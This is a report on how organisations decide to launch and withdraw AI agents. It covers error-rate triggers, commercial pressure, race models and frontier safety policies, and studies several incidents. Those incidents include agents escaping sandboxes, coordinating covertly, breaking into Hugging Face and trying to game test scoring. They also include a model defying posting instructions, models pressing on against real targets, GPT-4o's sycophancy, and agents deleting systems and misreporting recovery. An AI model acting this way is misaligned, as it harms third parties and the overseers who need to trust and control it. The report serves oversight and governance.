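An organisation should decide before launch what would make it withdraw an agent, because the people who approved the launch will later be tempted to explain away bad results. Some events should stop the agent the first time they happen. For the retailer, these might include disclosing one customer's data to another or making a payment that the retailer's systems should have blocked. Either would show that a control that the approval depended on had failed.

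For ordinary mistakes, the organisation needs to set an acceptable error rate instead. Suppose the four department heads accept that 0.5% of the agent's decisions will be wrong, and staff check all 2,000 decisions it makes in the first month. They should expect to find about ten errors, but chance alone will produce more in some months.

| Errors that trigger withdrawal | Chance of stopping an agent with the accepted error rate | Chance of stopping an agent with double that rate |
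|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 53% |

A trigger of 20 would almost never stop a satisfactory agent, but it would miss an agent with twice the promised error rate nearly half the time. The retailer should probably choose 16, because a false alarm would mean some days of extra staff work, while a missed problem would continue into the second month at three times the volume. If staff checked only a tenth of the decisions, they would expect to find one error from a satisfactory agent and two from an unsatisfactory one, so no trigger could reliably separate the two within a month.

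A trigger also has to specify what happens if nobody responds. OpenAI's August rules for its research systems are a useful model. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop, so a tired or absent employee can't keep the system running by failing to decide. But OpenAI aimed to raise the alert within 30 minutes of monitoring flagging a concern, so with the teams' 30 minutes added, a model could continue for about an hour. For an agent that makes payments, an automatic stop followed by a human review would be safer.

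The supervisor in the retailer's plan can switch the agent off and send its cases back to employees, but only if the retailer still has enough employees to handle them. At ten minutes a claim, 20,000 claims a month would occupy about 21 full-time staff. If the retailer dismisses those staff in the first month, as Commonwealth Bank nearly did with 45 of its own, the supervisor will hesitate to switch the agent off, because every customer would then wait weeks for a refund. The retailer should keep enough trained people to take the claims back until the agent has worked at full volume through a busy season, and should count their wages as part of the cost of the launch.

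## How commercial pressure affects the decision

Commercial pressure can change a launch decision even if nobody orders the reviewers to approve the agent. A company may set a launch date before testing ends, cut the testers' time, or judge an agent by how much people use it. It may be reluctant to write off money it has spent or to disappoint customers and investors, and it may fear that a rival will launch first. The evidence for these effects is uneven. OpenAI has described one case in detail, but much of the other evidence comes from staff who resigned or from experiments that did not involve AI.

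### Launch dates and testing time

Testing usually comes last in a project, so if the launch date can't move, every earlier delay leaves less time for testing. Suppose the retailer wants its refund agent ready for Christmas and plans to test it on 3,000 claims over eight weeks. If the engineers finish three weeks late, the testers have five weeks left and get through only 1,875 claims. Even if the agent decides all of them correctly, the upper bound on its failures rises from 20 a month to 32, without anyone having decided to accept the extra risk.

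In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently been given only days to evaluate new models, compared with months for earlier ones.

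OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published the same month, gives part of the company's reasoning. OpenAI says it can now release better models more often, so it needs automated tests that suit a faster pace, with occasional deeper studies to check them. An automated test may do in a day what once took weeks, so less testing time doesn't always mean weaker evidence, although such a test finds only the faults it was designed to find.

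Short deadlines were still a problem in 2026. Apollo Research had access to GPT-6 Astra for only three days, and according to The Straits Times, OpenAI executives wanted quick testing so that models could be released on time. But companies do not always put release dates first. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

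Robinson called his former OpenAI colleagues smart and hard-working, but said the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

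He also said that he left rather than stay to push for reform because he and his colleagues were so busy that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. This kind of pressure leaves little trace in the records, because staff don't have time to write the proposals that executives would otherwise have to reject.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He also pointed to stronger security, more work with outside evaluators and better live monitoring. OpenAI's record partly supports his reply. The company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, and tests had found that model's faults before the public did. The September training pause fits Robinson's description better, since it followed a model's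 unplanned access to the internet.

Much of the disagreement is about which mistakes a company can risk making. Releasing a product and watching what happens is a reasonable way to discover an irritating tone of voice, which the company can correct within days, but a bad way to discover that an agent will break into other people's computers. Robinson's example of such a failure, the attack on Hugging Face, happened during a test, so it is better evidence about OpenAI's general standards of care than about its launch decisions. His comparison with reactors also has limits, because an operator may run one design for decades, while AI developers encounter new abilities in their systems every few months. This difference makes reactor operators' methods harder to copy, but it is hardly a reason to be less cautious.

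Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned, saying the company prioritized "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). In February 2026 a researcher named Sharma left Anthropic, writing of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, but nor are those who stay, who may own shares in the company and have reasons to keep quiet.

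### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o because users seemed to like it, even though some of its testers had doubts. GPT-4o powered ChatGPT, which was more a chatbot than an agent, but OpenAI has described the decision in unusual detail.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to a combination of changes that had each looked useful alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that ChatGPT users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

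The company then put the update through its usual review.

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skill and behaviour | Results were generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some disliked its tone, but nobody named sycophancy |
| Safety tests with the power to block a launch | These dealt mostly with malicious users |
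| Test for sycophancy | The launch process had none |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to withhold an update that had scored well. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

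The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not working as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. By then 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a brief mistake could reach many of them.

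OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a fault was testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over its conduct suggests that the first promise had some effect.

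The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers (Willison, 2025). OpenAI had also used user approval both to help train the model and to judge it, so the fault introduced in training was likely to improve the A/B results. The retailer would make the same mistake if it judged its refund agent by customers' ratings, since an agent that paid every claim would probably get the best ratings.

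OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival in its accounts, and a charity might also have trusted its users over a few testers' hunches. The case is therefore good evidence that users' approval can hide a fault, but weaker evidence that the wish for revenue led OpenAI to launch the update. The testers' concerns are also being judged in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would hold back many sound updates.

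### Money already spent and promises already made

People often put more money into a failing project if they chose it themselves. For *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions would get research money, and others were told that a predecessor had chosen. The students then learned how that division had performed and decided how much of a further $20 million it should get. When it had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from the others.

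*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) describes experiments in which managers who had decided to launch a product saw evidence that it was failing and had to choose whether to continue. Many stayed committed to the product. Committing to a stopping rule before the launch helped, as did giving the later decision to somebody new. The retailer's plan to withdraw its agent after 16 errors in the first month is a stopping rule. The retailer could also let someone who had not approved the launch decide whether the agent stays in use.

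Participants in these experiments did not risk their own money or jobs, and that risk might make real managers either more careful or more stubborn. Real managers may also know of good reasons to continue, and a better AI model may arrive within months and make a weak product viable.

The effect of promises to investors is harder to study because companies rarely say that such a promise forced a launch. The clearest sign of investors' power at OpenAI came in late 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned five days later after pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). Although the dispute was not about a particular launch, directors who remember it may hesitate to reverse the chief executive's launch decisions, which OpenAI relies on them to do if necessary.

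Commercial pressure can also threaten promises to customers. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence answers. According to Tech Brew, Hitzig feared that the need for revenue would gradually weaken such pledges, but she did not claim that OpenAI had already broken this one.

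Surveys find that companies that deploy AI face plenty of pressure to adopt it. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value, though only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". In a 2025 Harris Poll survey of about 500 chief executives for Dataiku, 74% said they could lose their jobs within two years if AI did not produce measurable gains. Both IBM and Dataiku sell AI products, and investing early is different from launching an unfit agent. VentureBeat's finding that half of organisations had shipped an agent or similar feature that passed its tests and then failed a customer is more relevant to launches, but it doesn't show whether the cause was haste or poor tests.

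### A model of the race between developers

Fear of rivals can lead careful companies to take risks that all of them would rather avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI is safe. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Every team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

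Suppose that everyone knows everyone's ability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the second team can expect a payoff of s(1 − e). To win instead, the second team would cut its own safety to that level but no lower, since below it losing is the better outcome. The leader stays ahead as long as s − s(1 − e), which equals se, is no more than Δ. It therefore chooses

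s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader raises the safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

More teams raise the chance of disaster because the best two are then likely to be closer together. The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

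| Number of teams | If nobody knows any team's ability | If everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The danger increases when teams know each other's abilities. Two teams that know they are almost level will both cut safety nearly to zero, while teams that don't know how they compare have less reason to cut it that far.

The percentages follow from the chosen values and are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, in which safety always slows development and nobody learns from smaller accidents. With ordinary products, however, several companies can make money at once, they launch repeatedly, and a company whose agent leaks customers' addresses suffers for it before its rivals do. The model fits the most extreme risks better, because the whole world shares the harm while the winner keeps most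 of the gain.

### Safety requirements that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that take account of what rivals do. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical ability without comparable protection. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid "a race to the bottom", it must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information showing that they are.

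OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and leave less harm for its own safeguards to prevent. A criminal who can already get help from one unprotected model gains less from a second. But several companies could each decide that their own contribution to the danger was small, even though the contributions together were large. The last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level, but the least careful developer still sets the minimum.

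OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary launch. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this step, so a rival's release could influence the group's decision without OpenAI announcing any change in its requirements.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had once described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, but the policy had always included an exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to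 pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, drops the implied promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors.

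| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
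| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first row resembles the result of the race model, in which a team with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without falling behind. The table doesn't cover the most worrying case, in which several developers are close together and some of them are careless. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. That is a stronger check than OpenAI's framework requires for the same kind of reasoning.

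The revision had causes other than competition. Anthropic (2026) says that its fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. By the time a longer laboratory study had finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the security that the old policy seemed to require. Semafor cites an executive who told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

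In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They feared that it would make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They came to see it more favourably, partly because the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

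Anthropic has since softened the revision. In April it added that it might pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It did pause some training that summer, even though it had given up its promise to do so. But when Anthropic doesn't pause, outsiders can no longer cite a rule that required it to.

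### When caution pays

Commercial pressure does not always lead organisations to launch. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training and held back models, even though doing so delayed products they could have sold.

The cost of an incident can make the cost of caution look small. OpenAI has said that it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, according to Bot Mutiny. At that rate, a month of review costs over $15 million, not counting staff time lost elsewhere or damage to the company's reputation. A committee that compares the cost of waiting with the possible loss from an incident should include the cost of such a review in that loss.

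Customers can also reward caution. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs argues that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in saying this publicly, but the argument is plausible for a bank choosing a supplier. Public attention adds to the pressure. In the week of Robinson's essay, AI executives met President Trump and signed a non-binding pledge to introduce more safety controls.

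This kind of pressure works best on failures that people can see. It works less well on failures like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which users liked in the A/B test. Outside pressure also tends to arrive after the harm. Several of the holds followed incidents, and they came in a period when both leading developers were slowing some of their work. Constantin reports that Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. A delay is less of a competitive disadvantage when the main rival is delaying too, so the holds are not evidence of what either company would do if the other were speeding up.

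### A race to the top and shared thresholds

Amodei has long argued that competition can improve safety. If one company adopts a good practice and still succeeds, staff, customers and governments press others to copy it. He calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic says its original policy was partly intended to encourage this, and points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed, and note that the frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

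The argument that companies will follow a good example is less convincing, however, for safeguards that would lose a company its lead than for publishing a framework, which is a fairly small burden. Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better safeguard applies only if the cost is similar or lower, and it doesn't include a promise to delay. Companies can also follow a competitor in weakening safeguards, and Williams and Freund fear they will copy the loss of the pause commitment. Anthropic has turned to industry-wide recommendations, which amounts to admitting that a good example is not enough for the most burdensome precautions.

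OpenAI proposes to address commercial pressure by holding developers to the same requirements. In September 2026, Lehane proposed that developers and governments agree on standards for measuring models' abilities and for "when and how development should slow or stop". He wants Congress to make safety requirements mandatory for the few companies at the frontier, while those companies start on voluntary standards of their own. He says a developer that can't meet a safety standard without slowing down should slow down.

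The race model shows why an agreement on safety could help. Suppose two teams have complete enmity and don't know each other's ability. If they race, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has a 25% chance of winning safely. If both agree to full safety, the more able team still wins, and each team's chance of winning safely rises to 50%. But a team that secretly cut its level to 0.8 would raise its own chance to 54% and reduce the other's to 32%, so the agreement needs some way of detecting cheating.

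Lehane does not say at what level of ability development should stop, and Anthropic's experience suggests that agreeing on one would be hard. Anthropic could not tell whether its own model had crossed a line in biology, and rivals with money at stake are likely to disagree about each other's models. Unless somebody else did the measuring, a company would also still have the same reason to deny that it had reached the line. Another weakness of voluntary standards is that the companies write them, and may choose limits that they already meet or that newcomers can't afford. Lehane tries to protect newcomers by exempting small developers and those far from the frontier. But the exemption would have to end when one of them caught up, and he expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier.

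## Whether reviews caught the failures behind later incidents

An incident alone does not show that a launch review was careless, because the reviewers may have had no say over the system involved, or someone may have changed it after they approved it. To learn from an incident, an organisation needs to find out what its reviewers did.

| What the review did | How it could happen with the refund agent | What would help next time |
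|---|---|---|
| No gate applied | Engineers try the agent on live payments before anyone has approved it | Require approval for risky tests as well as launches |
| A gate applied but did not test for the failure | Nobody tried photographs with hidden instructions | Add the missing test |
| Reviewers saw the failure and accepted it | Testers reported a leaked address, and the department heads launched anyway | Make that fault a mandatory reason to hold |
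| The approved system changed afterwards | A reworded instruction made the agent reject valid claims | Rerun the tests after every change |
| The deployer granted more access than the review covered | An engineer gave the agent an administrator's password | Compare the agent's live permissions with the approved list |

Some incidents fit a single category. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update after testers said something felt off, so that failure was seen and accepted. DPD's chatbot began swearing after an update, so that failure came from a change after approval. Larger incidents tend to follow several decisions by different people, which may belong in different categories.

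### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws, using sandboxes without direct internet access. It switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, since these would have hidden the models' full ability. Agents running on the models got out of the sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

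The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and 700 joined the attack. The most common aim in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could get it to accept answers obtained by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

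The incident belongs mainly in the "no gate" category, because OpenAI was not preparing to release the main model and so no release gate applied to it. But OpenAI's staff had chances to stop the work. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The incident therefore also counts as a failure that was seen and accepted, though by on-call staff rather than a launch committee.

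The decision that most resembled a gate came in early July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared service. OpenAI's security team investigated, closed the holes it had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the problem did not recognise the importance of the messages between agents. They had reviewed the system's security but not the models' conduct, and by the next day the agents had built a new message board. An OpenAI employee quoted in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* said that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. Patching is sensible, but it does not reduce a model's tendency to look for other holes.

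Checking the model's behaviour during training might have revealed the problem earlier. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and that some had earned rewards for doing so.

The two employees whose warnings executives set aside thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. If their account is right, the executives knowingly accepted weak monitoring, which is different from knowing that agents would attack another company.

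### The week before OpenAI knew

OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face about a week after the break-in ended (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's internal network started an investigation, which on 20 July connected the agents to the break-in. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

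The delay was nine days, counted from the start of the break-in, or seven from its end. It was 23 days from the June alarm and about eight weeks from the first sightings in May, although those earlier signs pointed to misbehaviour inside OpenAI and not to an attack on anyone else. The alert that exposed the agents also came from OpenAI's own network. If the agents had left that network alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the attack.

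### Whether production safeguards would have prevented it

On 1 September OpenAI said that, based on tests it ran after the incident, it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. Its two August accounts contain the evidence.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI found afterwards | Limits of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous requests | They would have flagged the models' work on the test as unsafe | They would have stopped the test itself, which says little about conduct on permitted tasks |
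| The standard instructions and software around its products | Attempts to compromise off-limits systems can fall by a factor of more than 100 | The experiments were preliminary, and some attempts remain |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | The experiments were preliminary, and "most" leaves some out |
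| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in | This refers to the monitoring in place in August, not in July |

A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents are running. In OpenAI's later test with off-limits targets, Sol made an attempt in 56% of runs without safeguards. A hundredfold reduction would still leave attempts in roughly seven of every 1,200 runs, and in July a single agent's discovery helped hundreds of others. Auto-review might have stopped the remaining seven attempts, but OpenAI has not published a test of all the safeguards working together on the same runs. Its two accounts of the experiment also differ on whether the software and instructions were those of ChatGPT or Codex.

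Hindsight also weakens the evidence on monitoring, because for its investigation OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to spot the kinds of behaviour that had already occurred. Alerts are useful only if somebody acts on them, and in June the staff on call received one but let the test continue.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

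The claim is plausible for an ordinary customer using Sol, who would have faced all of these protections at once. It is less relevant to the review process, because OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters when measuring ability. But it had no such reason to leave out monitoring, since a test can be monitored without changing the score. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. If its monitors were as good as it believes, its main mistake was in choosing where to use them.

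### A model that outlasted its tests

OpenAI tested the long-running model it described on 20 July before letting staff use it. But those tests had suited models that gave up when they met an obstacle, and this one kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post the results of an experiment only on the company's internal messaging service, while the experiment's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

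The review did not test for this failure, and OpenAI's deployment simulation, which generates only one step, would probably have missed it too. The problem appeared during internal use, when only some staff had access, and OpenAI presents the episode as evidence for releasing models in stages. That argument has some force, but the limits on access did not contain all the effects. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, other participants had already copied the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it.

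When OpenAI replayed such episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. It had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since staff regained access.

OpenAI published this reassuring account on the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face. A day later, it acknowledged that it had deliberately left the new safeguards out of the cybersecurity test. It had applied what it learned to staff use of the model but not to testing, where a persistent model could do at least as much damage.

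### One faulty test environment, several developers

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

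The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, while an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic could at first reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

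Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had described the targets as simulated in their written reasoning. It changed its mind in September and now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that investigators replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

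The revision affects how the incident is classified. In the first account, the failure was that nobody had properly checked the test environment before it was used. In the second, the models also had a fault that a release review should look for. Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misconduct this serious. The company had never set a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. But it had reported milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier system cards, so reviewers had seen part of the problem and gone ahead with release.

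Once Anthropic wrote a test of this kind, the fault was easy to find. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the simulated replications, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. At that rate, five independent runs would reveal the fault more than 99.9% of the time. Thousands of extra trials of the old tests might have revealed nothing, because the hard part was thinking of the situation. Sol's 56% in OpenAI's test would also have been easy to detect once someone had thought of the situation. But both companies wrote these tests with hindsight, and a reviewer in the spring would have had to pick this situation from a great many others.

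Anthropic also found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the targets as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. OpenAI's claim about its own monitors deserves some caution for the same reason.

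In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service during tests by Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal environment. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website in Irregular's tests, because it had the same name as a fictional target. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all relied on Irregular to keep their models off the internet. Meta was still investigating, and its public statements don't show whether its release review tested for such behaviour.

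The UK's AI Security Institute had a related problem for a different reason: it had deliberately given models internet access to download tools, but had not told them how they were allowed to use it. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions there.

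The organisations took very different lengths of time to notice.

| Incident | When the activity began | When the organisation responsible for the test found out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and Anthropic's research model | April or later | 24 July |
| Models at the UK institute | 25 July or later | 28 July |

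The institute was monitoring its systems and contained the activity within about an hour of spotting it. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done, so the evidence was in its own test records. But its first search missed the January incident, which staff found while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

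### When the agent can do more than it should

Incidents at companies that deploy agents are often less well documented, and the company may dispute that the agent was to blame. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*.

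Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 regions (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). It also called AI's involvement a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*).

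Amazon's and its employees' accounts both imply that Kiro had more access than a review should have allowed. Amazon told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person. As Amazon says, a person with those permissions could also have deleted the system, but a colleague would normally have checked that person's work. Amazon made such checks mandatory only after the incident.

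The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon first said this outage had not affected a customer-facing service. The software company Docker, which sells tools for running agents safely, says Amazon called the claim of a second incident "entirely false" in its published reply. There is too little public information to classify the reported outage.

The deletion of a customer's database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 is better documented, because the customer described it online as it happened. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no more changes. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit did not dispute the agent's role, and its chief executive, Amjad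 Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

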